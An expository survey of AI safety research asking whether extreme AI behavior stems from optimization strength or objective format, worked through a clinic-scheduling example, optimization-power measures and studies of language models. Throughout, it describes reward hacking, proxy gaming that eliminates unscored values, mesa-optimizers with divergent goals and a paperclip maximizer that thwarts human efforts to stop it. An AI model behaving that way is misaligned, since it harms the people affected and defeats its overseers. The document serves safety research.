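# Optimization Strength Versus Objective Format as the Source of Extreme AI Behavior

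## Objectives, optimizers and extreme outcomes

People usually direct an artificial intelligence (AI) system by giving it a way to score results. A chess program scores a win above a loss, and a chatbot in training earns a higher score for answers that human raters prefer. The system, or the training process that shapes it, then looks for behavior that scores well. This causes problems when behavior that scores well leads to a bad result. AI safety researchers, who study how AI systems might cause harm and how to prevent it, worry most about capable systems that could reach a very high score through a result nobody would accept.

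Small cases of extreme behavior are common and are known as reward hacking, in which a system exploits a loophole in its scoring rule to score well without doing what its designers intended. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) note in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that most examples in the literature are benign and that designers can typically fix the scoring rule. There is disagreement about what would turn a loophole into a disaster. The *format view* is that extreme behavior comes mainly from scalar objectives, which are scoring rules that give every outcome a single number. The *strength view* is that it comes mainly from how hard, how widely and over which options a system searches for a high score. A designer who accepts the format view will change the scoring rule, for instance by giving the system several goals or capping the score. A designer who accepts the strength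 view will restrain the search and may consider a new scoring rule irrelevant.

### Objectives, policies and proxies

An *agent* is any system that takes in observations and picks actions, such as a household robot or a program that draws up staff rosters. Its *objective* is the rule by which it ranks outcomes or the plans that lead to them. The *objective format* is the mathematical form of that rule. The rule may assign one number to each outcome (a *scalar* objective) or keep several components separate (a *plural* objective). It may put goals in strict order of priority, set a pass mark, or leave some pairs of outcomes unranked. An objective is *bounded* if its score cannot rise above a fixed level, and scalar objectives can be bounded.

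The most familiar scalar objective is the *utility function*, which economists use to represent preferences. It assigns numbers to outcomes so that the gamble a person prefers always has the higher expected utility, which is the probability-weighted average of those numbers. Only the ranking of gambles matters, so doubling every number or adding 100 to each represents the same preferences. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn by trial and error from numerical feedback, the usual scalar objective is a *reward function*.

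A *policy* is the agent's full rule of conduct, which fixes what it does in each situation it may meet. Marklund and colleagues write ρ(o | π) for the probability that policy π leads to outcome o, and r(o) for the reward attached to that outcome. An agent that *maximizes* r picks a policy π for which the sum over all outcomes

Σ ρ(o | π) · r(o)

is as large as any policy can make it. Reward in their model depends on the outcome alone, however the agent got there, and they call objectives of this kind consequentialist. Designers can instead score the actions themselves, as they do when they train a system to imitate people.

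Much of reinforcement learning rests on the reward hypothesis, the idea that a sum like this can capture any goal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) attributes it to Richard Sutton, who proposed that all goals and purposes amount to maximizing the expected total of one numerical signal. The paper identifies the conditions that goals must meet for the hypothesis to hold.

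Calling an agent a *maximizer* is a claim about how it works. The SatisfIA project, which designs agents that do not maximize, uses the word in *aspiration based designs 1 informal introduction* only for an agent whose decision procedure takes an objective, runs an algorithm that looks for the action with the highest expected score, and outputs that action. Without the condition about the algorithm, every agent would qualify, because for any action one can afterwards invent a function that the action maximizes.

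Designers can seldom write down everything they want, because high-level human goals are hard to express in precise mathematical terms. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), this difficulty arises even before training begins. The objective designers give the agent is a *proxy* for the intended one. A common way to get a proxy is to show people pairs of outputs, record which they choose, and train a neural network to predict the choices. The scores implicit in the network become the reward. A proxy's *coverage* is the extent to which it includes everything that people would mind losing. *Goodhart's law* holds that a measure that tracks a goal tends to stop tracking it once somebody optimizes the measure.

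*Optimization strength* is how far an agent's choice of plan shifts towards high scores compared with a *baseline*. The baseline is the distribution of plans that would occur without optimization, for example from a system that imitates people. Researchers measure optimization strength in several ways. Agents also differ in their *search space*, the set of plans they can consider and carry out.

An *extreme outcome* is one in which some quantity reaches or nears the limit of what is possible. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2016 wiki page *Edge instantiation* gives the example of an agent tasked with producing as many smiling faces as it can. The agent makes them the size of molecules, because the smallest faces allow the highest count. Such a result satisfies the objective but looks like a weird extreme to a human observer.

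Extreme behavior causes harm when it drives a quantity that people care about to its limit. A chess program that wins every game is extreme but harmless. Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe strictly, as performance below a threshold that is no higher than the performance of the best policy containing no information about the world or the designers' wishes. By this definition, a catastrophic agent typically does worse than an untrained robot that falls over and stays on the floor.

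### Two readings of the paperclip story

Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, imagined a superintelligence whose top goal is to manufacture paperclips, and which turns first the earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. He thought it quite possible that such a machine would have no rival and could bring about almost any outcome and thwart anyone who tried to stop it.

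The paperclip maximizer's behavior can be blamed on its goal, because it values only one thing, or on its power, because a weak machine with the same goal would make only a few boxes of paperclips. Bostrom drew neither conclusion and instead proposed a better top goal, which he called friendliness. He saw an advantage in giving a machine one clearly identified top goal, since it would have no reason to replace that goal. The short post *Optimization & AI Risk* treats the paperclip maximizer as a system that optimizes too hard, but acknowledges in a footnote to a neighbouring example that a badly specified goal may share the blame.

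Several works emphasize the form of the goal. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, oppose scalar reward as a basis for general AI, partly on safety grounds, and prefer rewards with several components. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) connects the nightmare scenarios with developers who would force an AI to follow one strict utility function, using paperclips as the example. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) more mildly proposes recognizing the limitations of scalar rewards and staying open to other ways of describing an agent's goals.

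Other researchers emphasize optimization strength. Marklund and colleagues trace catastrophic risk to extraordinary competence. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, warn of overoptimization and recommend designs that limit it. The essay *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* treats optimality as the source of danger and agents as the means by which it does harm. *Embedded Agency* (2019) associates four forms of Goodhart's law with successively higher levels of optimization power.

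Two positions don't fit neatly into the division between optimization strength and objective format. SatisfIA rejects maximizing any function of the state of the world, so it objects to both the maximizing and the function. Yudkowsky attributes weird extremes to the search for a maximum over a large space of solutions, but his possible remedies include full coverage of human values as well as limited optimization.

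### A clinic with ten hours

To examine the dispute in a small case, suppose an AI divides ten working hours at a clinic among three tasks: *a* hours for seeing patients, *b* for answering calls and *c* for cleaning. Each is a whole number, and *a* + *b* + *c* = 10. For each value of *c*, *a* can be any whole number from 0 to 10 − *c*, and *b* is whatever remains. That gives 11 − *c* plans for each *c*, and 11 + 10 + … + 1 = 66 plans in all.

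The designers score each plan by a + b, the total hours spent on patients and callers. The objective omits cleaning, but the people who use the clinic care about it, and a plan with no cleaning is a disaster. For simplicity, suppose one hour of cleaning is enough to prevent a disaster.

| Hours of cleaning (c) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
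| Number of plans | 11 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Score (a + b) | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Of the 66 plans, 11 leave out cleaning, so an AI that picked a plan uniformly at random would leave it out 16.7% of the time. This random choice is the baseline. It is less reassuring than the baseline in Marklund and colleagues' model, where random behavior is safe.

Now suppose the AI maximizes a + b. The hours total 10, so a + b = 10 − c, and each hour of cleaning lowers the score by one point. The maximum, 10, occurs only where c = 0. Eleven plans reach it, from ten hours of patients and no calls to ten hours of calls and no patients. None of them includes any cleaning, so the chance of disaster rises from 16.7% to 100% however the AI breaks the tie.

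Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, has observed that when a system optimizes a function of many variables and the objective depends on only some of them, it will often set the others to extreme values. *If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what's the problem?*, part of the online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, includes his remark. The clinic is one such case, with three variables and an objective that counts two of them.

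Russell's "often" is a necessary qualification. Cleaning goes to zero at the clinic because it uses the same ten hours as patients and calls. If a contractor cleaned at night, without using any of those hours, an AI that maximized a + b would have no reason to cut cleaning or to keep it. So the extreme outcome requires both an objective that leaves something out and a shared resource that the optimizer can take away from it.

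### What would count as evidence

The clinic example does not establish that optimization strength, rather than objective format, causes extreme outcomes. The search went from a random draw to full maximization while the objective stayed the same, but the only objective tested was a scalar, a + b. A defender of the format view can reply that an objective with a different format would have avoided the extreme outcome under the same search. Deciding between the two views requires varying each factor while holding the other fixed.

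The test of the strength view keeps the objective a + b and the same 66 plans, and changes only how hard the AI searches. The AI might draw one plan at random, draw a handful and keep the highest-scoring one, or inspect all 66. If it chooses no-cleaning plans more often as it searches harder, that is evidence that strength matters, but if their share stays near 16.7%, that is evidence against the strength view.

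To test the effect of format, the designers have the AI inspect all 66 plans every time and change only the format of the objective. They might keep patients and calls as two separate scores, or replace the open-ended total with a pass mark. If the AI's chosen plans then include cleaning again, that supports the view that the format caused the extreme behavior. If the AI still settles on plans with c = 0, or accepts them as readily as before, the format was not the cause.

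Cleaning has to stay out of the objective throughout the format test, and this condition is easy to break. A designer who replaces a + b with three separate scores for patients, calls and cleaning has changed both the format and the coverage. Fewer disasters would then be weak evidence about format, because the improvement might come entirely from counting cleaning. The proper control is a single-number objective with the same coverage, such as a + b plus a bonus for at least one hour of cleaning. The same confusion can arise outside the clinic, because many proposals for plural objectives add components that the old objective lacked.

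*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) reports experiments that test the strength half of this design on trained systems. The researchers held the environment and the proxy reward fixed and enlarged the model, as a stand-in for greater optimization power. As the models grew, the proxy reward rose and the true reward fell, sometimes quite suddenly. In one environment, which resembles the clinic, the proxy combined the number of infections with the severity of social distancing, while the true reward also took political cost into account. These results are evidence that strength matters when the proxy is flawed. They don't show whether format matters, because every proxy in the comparison was a single number.

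The cleanest formal separation of the two factors has a similar limit. The optimizer that Cross and colleagues define takes three inputs: a starting distribution p over states of the world, a value function g, and a number k for optimizing power. At k = 0, the optimizer leaves p unchanged. As k grows without limit, nearly all the probability moves to states where g is close to its highest value. Either k or g can therefore be changed while the other is held fixed. In the clinic example, p would give each of the 66 plans an equal chance and g would be a + b. But g must assign each state one real number, so changing g can change what the objective rewards but not its format.

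The full format test requires a definition of optimizing "equally hard" that applies to objectives of different formats, including those with no single score to maximize. The clinic example has a rough version of this, since under either objective the AI checks all 66 plans and picks one that no other plan beats.

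## What optimization strength means and how it is measured

Checking every plan works as a standard of hard optimization at the clinic because the list of plans is short and the same for every agent. This standard fails when one agent can think of plans that another can't, or when one agent's goal covers a ten-hour roster and another's covers the next fifty years.

### Hardness, reach and search space

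People who call an AI a strong optimizer may be referring to any of three properties. *Hardness* is how selective the agent is among the plans it has. *Reach* is how much of the world its objective and planning cover, counted in variables, people and years. The third is the size of its search space.

Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, is very hard and has almost no reach. Its objective covers only the result of the game, it plans no further than the end of the game, and it searches only legal moves. The wiki page *Optimization*, which Yudkowsky last edited in May 2026, treats Stockfish as a clear example of an optimizer because an observer can predict its victory much more easily than its next move. More computing power would make Stockfish harder still, but it would not let the program distract its opponent or tamper with the clock.

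An office assistant program at the clinic might have access to the email system, the payroll and the suppliers' contracts, with the goal of raising patient numbers over the next five years. If it generates three plans and picks the one with the highest forecast number of patients, it is applying very little selection. But one of those plans may be to cancel the cleaning contract, which Stockfish could not do however hard it optimized.

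A search space can also grow without any gain in ability. In a comment on Yudkowsky's 2008 post *Measuring Optimization Power*, a village idiot learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. Access to the money gives him options that Einstein doesn't have, but nobody would call him more intelligent than Einstein.

A larger model may select more carefully among the plans it has, but it may also think of plans that a smaller one would miss. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* used larger models to stand in for greater optimization power, so it may have raised hardness and widened the search space together. Designers can change the three properties separately, for example by shortening an agent's planning horizon or withholding access to payroll.

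### Bits of optimization

The best-known measure of hardness is the one that Yudkowsky (2008) proposed in *Measuring Optimization Power*. Take all the plans that score at least as well as the chosen plan x, find the probability that the baseline P0 would pick one of them, and take the negative base-2 logarithm:

bits(x) = −log2 P0(plans that score at least as well as x)

Each additional bit halves the size of the target. A result that only one random try in a million would match comes to 19.9 bits. The formula uses only the ranking of the plans, so doubling every score does not change the number of bits.

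At the clinic, with a uniform random draw as the baseline, 11 of the 66 plans reach the maximum of a + b, so maximizing a + b takes log2(66/11) = 2.6 bits. If the AI maximizes *a* alone, only the plan with ten hours of patients reaches the maximum, which takes log2(66) = 6.0 bits. The second AI is much more selective but does no more harm to cleaning, since both AIs leave it out. The best plans that include an hour of cleaning score 9 on a + b, and 21 plans score at least 9, so reaching that score takes log2(66/21) = 1.7 bits. That is less than one bit below the 2.6 bits that lead to the disastrous plans with no cleaning.

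Bits measure how small the target is, which can differ from how hard it is to find. Another commenter compared two tasks that each require a string of ten million zeros and ones. In one task, no two neighboring digits may differ. Only two strings qualify, so success takes 9,999,999 bits, yet a few lines of code can achieve it. In the other, the string must play as a pleasant song. Many more strings qualify, so the bit count is lower, although the task is far harder. Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy because people see the pattern at once, and that a measure of impressiveness would have to be built on top of the simpler measure. A later commenter distinguished *power*, which shows in results, from *effort*, the resources the search uses.

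The count also depends on whether one measures outcomes or plans. Suppose an AI's only goal is that a coin not come up heads on its next flip. About half of all unoptimized outcomes satisfy the goal, so success is worth about one bit. One commenter pointed out that this is still true if the AI vaporizes the coin and then builds a structure around a star to power its checks that the coin is gone. An outcome-based count can thus miss the extreme behavior that most worries safety researchers. Yudkowsky originally did the calculation for outcomes, but he noted that it extends to plans if one knows their likely consequences and has a utility function. If plans are scored by their probability of success, one that makes failure almost impossible could be one in billions, and its count would be high.

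Luck also complicates the measurement. A random draw at the clinic picks a no-cleaning plan one time in six and scores the same 2.6 bits as a deliberate maximizer. To tell the two apart, an observer has to look at the agent's whole pattern of choices.

### Best-of-n sampling and KL divergence

In *best-of-n sampling*, the agent draws n plans from the baseline, scores them and keeps the best, so a larger n means stronger optimization. If a share q of the baseline is excellent, the chance of getting an excellent plan is 1 − (1 − q)^n. When no two plans tie, the best of n draws lies on average in the top 1/(n + 1) of the baseline, so each doubling of n adds roughly one bit of optimization, and a thousand draws give about ten bits.

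*Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, compares the agent's choice probabilities P with the baseline probabilities P0:

D(P ‖ P0) = Σ P(x) · log2[P(x) / P0(x)]

The ratio P(x)/P0(x) is how many times more likely the agent is than the baseline to choose plan x. The divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio over the agent's choices. It is zero only if the agent and the baseline choose every plan with the same probability.

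An AI that picks at random among the 11 best plans for a + b gives each a probability of 1/11 instead of 1/66, so its divergence is log2(6) = 2.6 bits, the same as Yudkowsky's count. The two measures can differ because KL divergence counts any departure from the baseline, including departures that don't improve the score. An AI that always schedules ten hours of patients has a divergence of 6.0 bits, even though ten other plans score just as well on a + b. An AI that always schedules ten hours of cleaning also has a divergence of 6.0 bits, but zero bits on Yudkowsky's measure, since every plan scores at least as well.

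Designers can use the divergence to hold an agent back. Let s(x) be the score of plan x, and suppose the agent chooses the probabilities P that make

Σ P(x) · s(x) − (1/λ) · Σ P(x) · ln[P(x) / P0(x)]

as large as possible. The first sum is the average score. The second is the KL divergence in natural logarithms, and 1/λ is the price of each unit of it. At the best choice of P, shifting a little probability from one plan to another cannot raise the total. The gain from extra probability must therefore equal the same constant m for every plan:

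s(x) − (1/λ) · (ln[P(x) / P0(x)] + 1) = m

Rearranging gives ln[P(x)/P0(x)] = λ·s(x) − (1 + λm). The part in brackets is the same for all plans, so it only rescales the probabilities until they add up to 1. The result is the penalized choice rule:

P(x) ∝ P0(x) · exp(λ · s(x))

The number λ is the *optimization pressure*. At λ = 0 the rule reproduces the baseline, and as λ grows, probability concentrates on the highest-scoring plans, similar to the effect of increasing k in Cross and colleagues' optimizer. At the clinic with λ = 1, each extra point of score makes a plan e ≈ 2.7 times as likely.

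The table applies both methods to the clinic, with a + b as the score and a uniform random draw as the baseline.

| How the AI chooses | Average score | KL divergence (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| One random draw | 6.67 | 0 |
| Penalized rule, λ = 0.5 | 8.86 | 0.6 |
| Best of 4 draws | 9.17 | 0.9 |
| Penalized rule, λ = 1 | 9.51 | 1.3 |
| Best of 10 draws | 9.81 | 1.9 |
| Penalized rule, λ = 2 | 9.86 | 2.0 |
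| Full maximization, ties broken at random | 10 | 2.6 |

Most of the gain in score comes early. The penalized rule also has the highest average score possible for its divergence, because any other rule with the same divergence and a higher average would have been the solution to the maximization above. The value of λ means little by itself, since doubling every score has the same effect as doubling λ. Divergence in bits doesn't depend on the score's units, so it is the better scale for comparing agents.

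### The choice of baseline

All these measures depend heavily on the choice of baseline. In the clinic example, the count of 2.6 bits assumes a roster in whole hours. If the roster uses half-hours, there are 231 plans, 21 of which leave out cleaning, so the same decision to skip cleaning takes 3.5 bits. With a roster in minutes, it takes 8.2 bits. The count rises because the day is divided more finely, even though the AI is no more ruthless.

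Suppose instead that the baseline imitates the current staff, who skip cleaning one day in a hundred. Skipping it now takes 6.6 bits. If the staff never skip cleaning, P0 is zero for plans that skip it, and the number of bits is infinite. The penalized rule multiplies by P0, so it never chooses those plans, whatever the value of λ. A cautious baseline can therefore protect things that the objective omits.

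Critics noticed this dependence on a baseline early. *How to measure optimisation power* objects that the phrase "a million random tries" has no exact meaning. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) makes the baseline explicit as a default distribution over outcomes, meaning the outcomes expected if the agent does nothing or if it takes some default action. These two readings can give very different baselines. For example, patients would probably fare much worse overnight if their nurse did nothing than if the nurse followed the usual routine.

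Yudkowsky pointed out that people tend to use their own competence as the baseline, so they give almost no credit to solutions that seem obvious to them. He thought this was one reason people in 2008 saw no progress in AI. Researchers therefore have to fix the set of plans and the baseline before they compare how hard two agents optimize.

### Selected by training versus searching

A system can produce highly optimized results without doing any optimizing itself. For example, a player who follows a table listing the right move for every position in checkers never loses. On any measure of optimization strength based on results, the table scores as high as a program that works out each move, even though the search took place earlier, when somebody built the table.

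*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) made this distinction central. It defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, policies or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. Training fits this definition because it adjusts a model's parameters until the model scores well. The trained model may also fit it, in which case the paper calls it a *mesa-optimizer*. A mesa-optimizer's internal objective may differ from the one used in training.

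In a 2008 post, Yudkowsky makes a related point about Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Its programmers did the work of optimization once, when they built it, while the machine had to optimize again in each game.

The difference matters most when circumstances change. If a new rule adds a move to checkers, the table has no entry for it, but a searching program can use the move to pursue the same goal as before. An agent that searches can find an extreme plan that training never rewarded. A model that only reproduces trained behavior is more likely to do something familiar or fail haphazardly, though it can still be harmful if training rewarded harmful behavior.

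### Do current models act as consistent optimizers?

Much of the recent evidence concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether such models fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by being erratic. They put the same question or task to a model at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

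Bias is the error of the model's average answer, and variance is the scatter of its answers around that average. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the total error that comes from variance, a number between 0 and 1.

Suppose a question has four options, A is correct, and error-incoherence is measured with squared distances. A model that answers B all 30 times has an error-incoherence of 0. A model that guesses evenly among the four has 0.5, because its answers vary and their average is also wrong. A model that answers A 27 times and B three times has 0.9. A model that is nearly always right can therefore have a high error-incoherence.

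The main tests, run in the summer of 2025, covered the frontier models Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini and the Qwen3 family of open models. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, 500 software repair jobs and questions about safety-relevant behavior such as self-preservation. Longer reasoning was associated with higher error-incoherence in all of these settings, even when the researchers compared short and long attempts at the same question, with similar accuracy in both groups. Averaging answers over several attempts reduced the scatter in inverse proportion to the number of attempts. Comparing attempts at the same question controls for difficulty but doesn't establish the cause, since a long argument may make more of the answer options look defensible.

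Model size had less consistent effects. As Qwen3 models grew to 32 billion parameters, their errors became more coherent on easy questions and less coherent on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models, from about 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate an optimizer that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a four-dimensional bowl-shaped function. As these models grew, their bias fell much faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues interpret this as models learning the right objective before learning to pursue it reliably. They argue that language models are not optimizers by default and that making them optimizers takes considerable effort.

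The blogger RobertM disputed much of this in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*. He pointed out that coherence held steady or rose with size in most of the experiments. He also objected that the small models' bias in the bowl experiment came from a lack of ability, not from pursuing a wrong goal. By the paper's measure, an extremely capable model could count as highly incoherent if its tiny errors were mostly scatter, while a rock would count as coherent. In reply to the claim that optimizers are rare among all possible systems, the post argues that systems that write grammatical English are just as rare, and training produces them anyway.

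One of the paper's researchers agreed in the comments that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for alignment, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name for the quantity. The revised paper calls it "error-incoherence". Hägele and colleagues now describe its relationship with model size as inconsistent and the result about long tasks as their most robust.

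Hägele and colleagues divide bias into the model's departure from its training objective and the training objective's departure from what designers intended. They believe the second kind was negligible in their tasks, which had clear right answers. Where the training objective is poorly specified, they expect the second kind to dominate as models improve, because the other sources of error shrink. The clinic's a + b is a flawed proxy of this sort. Their experiments are therefore weak evidence against the view that optimizing a bad proxy hard is dangerous, although they count against the assumption that today's models pursue hidden goals of their own with machine-like consistency.

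Other researchers have tried to separate a model's ability from its use of that ability. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) defines goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities for a given goal. It measures the relevant abilities on subtasks, then checks whether models use them in combined tasks. Most models did not fully use their abilities, especially in gathering information. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) cautions that without such a check, consistent failure may reflect a lack of ability rather than a lack of goal-directed behavior.

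If a model's choices come from one scalar objective, they should fit a single ranking. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested this by having seven open models choose repeatedly between pairs of jokes, people in moral dilemmas, city populations and radioactive half-lives. One model chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman over the athlete. Across the models and tasks, such cycles were too systematic for any single ranking with independent random noise to explain. A mixture of several rankings often predicted the choices better, although in 8 of the 28 combinations of model and task the fitted mixture collapsed to a single ranking.

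Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, found more consistent choices in seven other models. They asked the models to choose between outcomes such as policies and numbers of lives saved in different countries, and one fitted ranking per model and domain predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. Both results can be right, because a single ranking may predict most choices and still fail a test designed to find a pattern in the exceptions. The items also differed.

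Zhou and Ackerman then tested whether the rankings influence what the models do. They gave each model pairs of writing tasks in which a sponsor would fund an outcome if the model's work won a competition. The two tasks differed only in whether the model had ranked that outcome high or low. Over 8,400 pairs, blind judges preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Work done after a direct appeal for effort won 76.8% of comparisons, so the models could do better when asked. A consistent ranking in a questionnaire is therefore poor evidence that a model optimizes for what it ranks highly. But the sponsor existed only in the prompt, and a model might respond differently where its work had real consequences.

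## Why hard optimization produces extreme outcomes

The evidence on language models does not settle how hard they optimize. The case for the strength view rests mostly on arguments about what happens when an agent optimizes hard, which researchers have backed with theorems and simulations. These arguments describe different mechanisms and depend on different assumptions.

### Variables that the objective omits

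*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a general model of the problem that Russell described and the clinic illustrates. The state of the world is a list of L attributes, and people's utility rises with each of them. A robot receives a proxy for that utility that depends on only J of the attributes, where J < L. Every attribute uses up some of a limited resource, which restricts the possible states, and each attribute has a minimum value.

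The robot raises its proxy score as far as it can. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute the proxy omits is at its minimum. Suppose the proxy omits cleaning, and cleaning is still above its minimum. The robot could then raise its score by cutting cleaning slightly and spending the freed resources on patients, so the state is not final.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that this result alone doesn't imply disaster. In their main example, a system ranks online content, and its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention. The proxy counts only ad revenue and engagement quality.

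Suppose that the floors are zero and the system starts with 2 units of each counted attribute and 6 of each omitted one, for a utility of 16. As the robot raises the counted attributes, utility climbs to a peak of 20, with 5 units of each attribute. The robot can still improve its score, so it keeps taking from the omitted attributes, diversity and well-being, until both are gone. It ends with about 7.1 units of each counted attribute and a utility of 14.1, lower than at the start. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same eventual loss for every pair of attributes the proxy could include.

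A fall from 16 to 14.1 is a loss but not a catastrophe. Their second theorem gives the condition for unlimited loss, which is that no attribute can rise or fall forever while utility stays above a fixed level. If this holds, the robot will push utility below any chosen level, however low, provided that the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. If it doesn't hold, some incomplete proxies can rise as far as possible without permanently lowering utility. For example, suppose people valued an hour with patients exactly as much as an hour of cleaning, and the robot could always trade one for the other. Moving hours from cleaning to patients would then leave utility unchanged, no matter how many it moved.

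The model also assumes that all attributes compete for the same resource, which rules out the contractor who cleans at night. It further assumes that the proxy rises with every increase in the attributes it counts, so the theorem doesn't cover objectives whose scores level off. The result therefore supports the strength view only for objectives that omit something people value and whose scores never level off.

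### The geometry of maximization

A proxy can include everything people care about and still give the parts the wrong weights. To analyze this case, researchers describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, a record called its *occupancy measure*:

η(s, a) = Σ γ^t · Pr(the agent is in state s and takes action a at time t)

The sum runs over all times t, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight. A policy's expected total reward is the sum of η(s, a) · R(s, a) over all states and actions, where R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, so expected total reward is linear in the occupancy measure η.

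The occupancy measures of all policies form a *polytope*, a flat-sided shape such as a triangle or a cube, usually in many dimensions. Its corners correspond to deterministic policies, which always take the same action in a given state. A linear function on a polytope reaches its maximum at a corner, though other points on an edge or face may tie with it. So for any reward, at least one of the best policies is at a corner.

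Suppose the clinic's AI assigns each hour separately and chooses between patients, calls and cleaning with fixed probabilities. This problem has one state and three actions, so the polytope is a triangle whose corners are all patients, all calls and all cleaning. A uniformly random AI is at the center and assigns an average of 3.3 hours to each task. The score a + b is highest along the whole edge between all patients and all calls, where the AI assigns no cleaning.

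A corner of the polytope need not be an extreme outcome, however. If the AI chooses whole rosters, as in the original example, the polytope has 66 corners, one for each roster. The roster with four hours of patients, three of calls and three of cleaning is a corner, and so is the one with ten hours of patients. If the mixed roster had the highest reward, a perfect maximizer would choose it every day and the clinic would stay clean. The geometry implies that a maximizer can commit fully to whichever roster scores best. That choice is extreme only under a further assumption about the reward, such as a score that keeps rising with patient hours.

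*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses the polytope to explain why optimizing a proxy often helps at first and then does harm. Let R0 be the true reward and R1 the proxy. Each defines a direction in the space of the polytope, and the angle between the directions measures how much the rewards disagree. If the angle is zero, the two rewards rank all policies identically. Starting from a random policy in the interior, the optimizer moves in the direction of R1, which also raises R0 if the angle is less than 90 degrees. When the path reaches a wall of the polytope, it has to turn and follow the wall, and R0 may fall from then on.

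The clinic's triangle shows how this can happen. Suppose people value an hour of patients at 2, calls at 3 and cleaning at 1, ignoring for now the disaster from missing cleaning. The proxy mistakenly gives these tasks 2, 1 and 0 points.

| Stage of optimization | Patients | Calls | Cleaning | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 10 | 20 |
| Cleaning runs out | 6.7 | 3.3 | 0 | 16.7 | 23.3 |
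| Full maximization | 10 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

The fastest way to raise the proxy is to move hours from cleaning to patients, which also raises the true reward. Once no cleaning hours are left, the AI can raise the proxy further only by moving hours from calls to patients, and the true reward falls back to where it started.

In this example, the two rewards are 60 degrees apart, and the proxy points 30 degrees away from the direction straight into the wall. The true reward can start to fall at a wall only if the first angle is larger than the second, so a more accurate proxy is less likely to cause a decline. Karwowski and colleagues also prove that the proxy reward gained per unit of movement never increases along the path. The proxy therefore points more directly into each successive wall, and the risk of a decline grows with further optimization.

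They tested how common the pattern is in small simulated worlds, including grids, grids with a cliff, branching trees and worlds with random transitions. For each world, they drew a true reward and a second reward at random, then blended the two in different proportions to make ten proxies. They optimized each proxy with increasing pressure. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the 30,400 resulting data points.

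In the other 80.7%, optimizing the proxy fully gave at least as much true reward as stopping at any earlier point. Hard optimization of an imperfect proxy therefore does not always cause a decline. But the 19.3% figure is a poor guide to how often real systems would fail, because it depends on the mix of worlds and proxies tested. Each true reward was also random, so the worlds contained no equivalent of cleaning, where losing one thing ruins everything else. The figure counts declines of any size, and a policy may still do better than a random policy after a decline.

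In further experiments, more distant proxies led to larger declines, with a correlation of 0.29. Agents that gave more weight to the future also had slightly larger declines. The number of states had no significant effect, and a larger number of actions was associated with very slightly smaller declines, with a correlation of −0.06. This is evidence against the idea that a wider search space is harmful in itself. But in a randomly generated world, additional actions are no more likely than existing ones to be loopholes, whereas a real agent's additional options might include access to its own scoring system.

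Karwowski and colleagues derived a stopping rule that gives stronger support to the strength view. If the designers know that the true reward is within some angle of the proxy, the rule halts optimization as soon as a further step could lower any reward within that angle. At the clinic, with an angle of 60 degrees, it stops the AI when cleaning runs out, which is where the true reward peaks. In the simulations, the rule prevented every decline in the true reward without changing the proxy, but it gave up between 10% and 44% of that reward on average, depending on the type of world.

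A small error in the reward can lead to a large error in behavior. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyzes proxies that give a little reward for an instrumental goal, which is useful only as a means to an end. Suppose reaching the real goal earns 100 points but takes a thousand steps each time, for an average of 0.1 points per step. If the proxy mistakenly gives 0.2 points per step for holding on to the means, the best policy under the proxy is to hold on to them forever, even though the mistaken reward is 500 times smaller than the reward for reaching the goal.

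### Why the tail of the error matters

Scott Garrabrant, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, has argued that optimization amplifies small errors. A scoring error that hardly matters for a typical plan can determine which plan is chosen, because a search for high scores favors plans whose scores are too high.

Garrabrant distinguishes four forms of Goodhart's law. In the *regressional* form, selecting for a high measure also selects for error in the measure. In the *extremal* form, the relationship between measure and goal breaks down at unobserved extreme values. In the *causal* form, the measure and the goal are correlated, but raising the measure does not advance the goal. In the *adversarial* form, other agents manipulate the measure for their own purposes. The regressional and extremal forms are the most relevant here because they require only an imperfect measure and a search.

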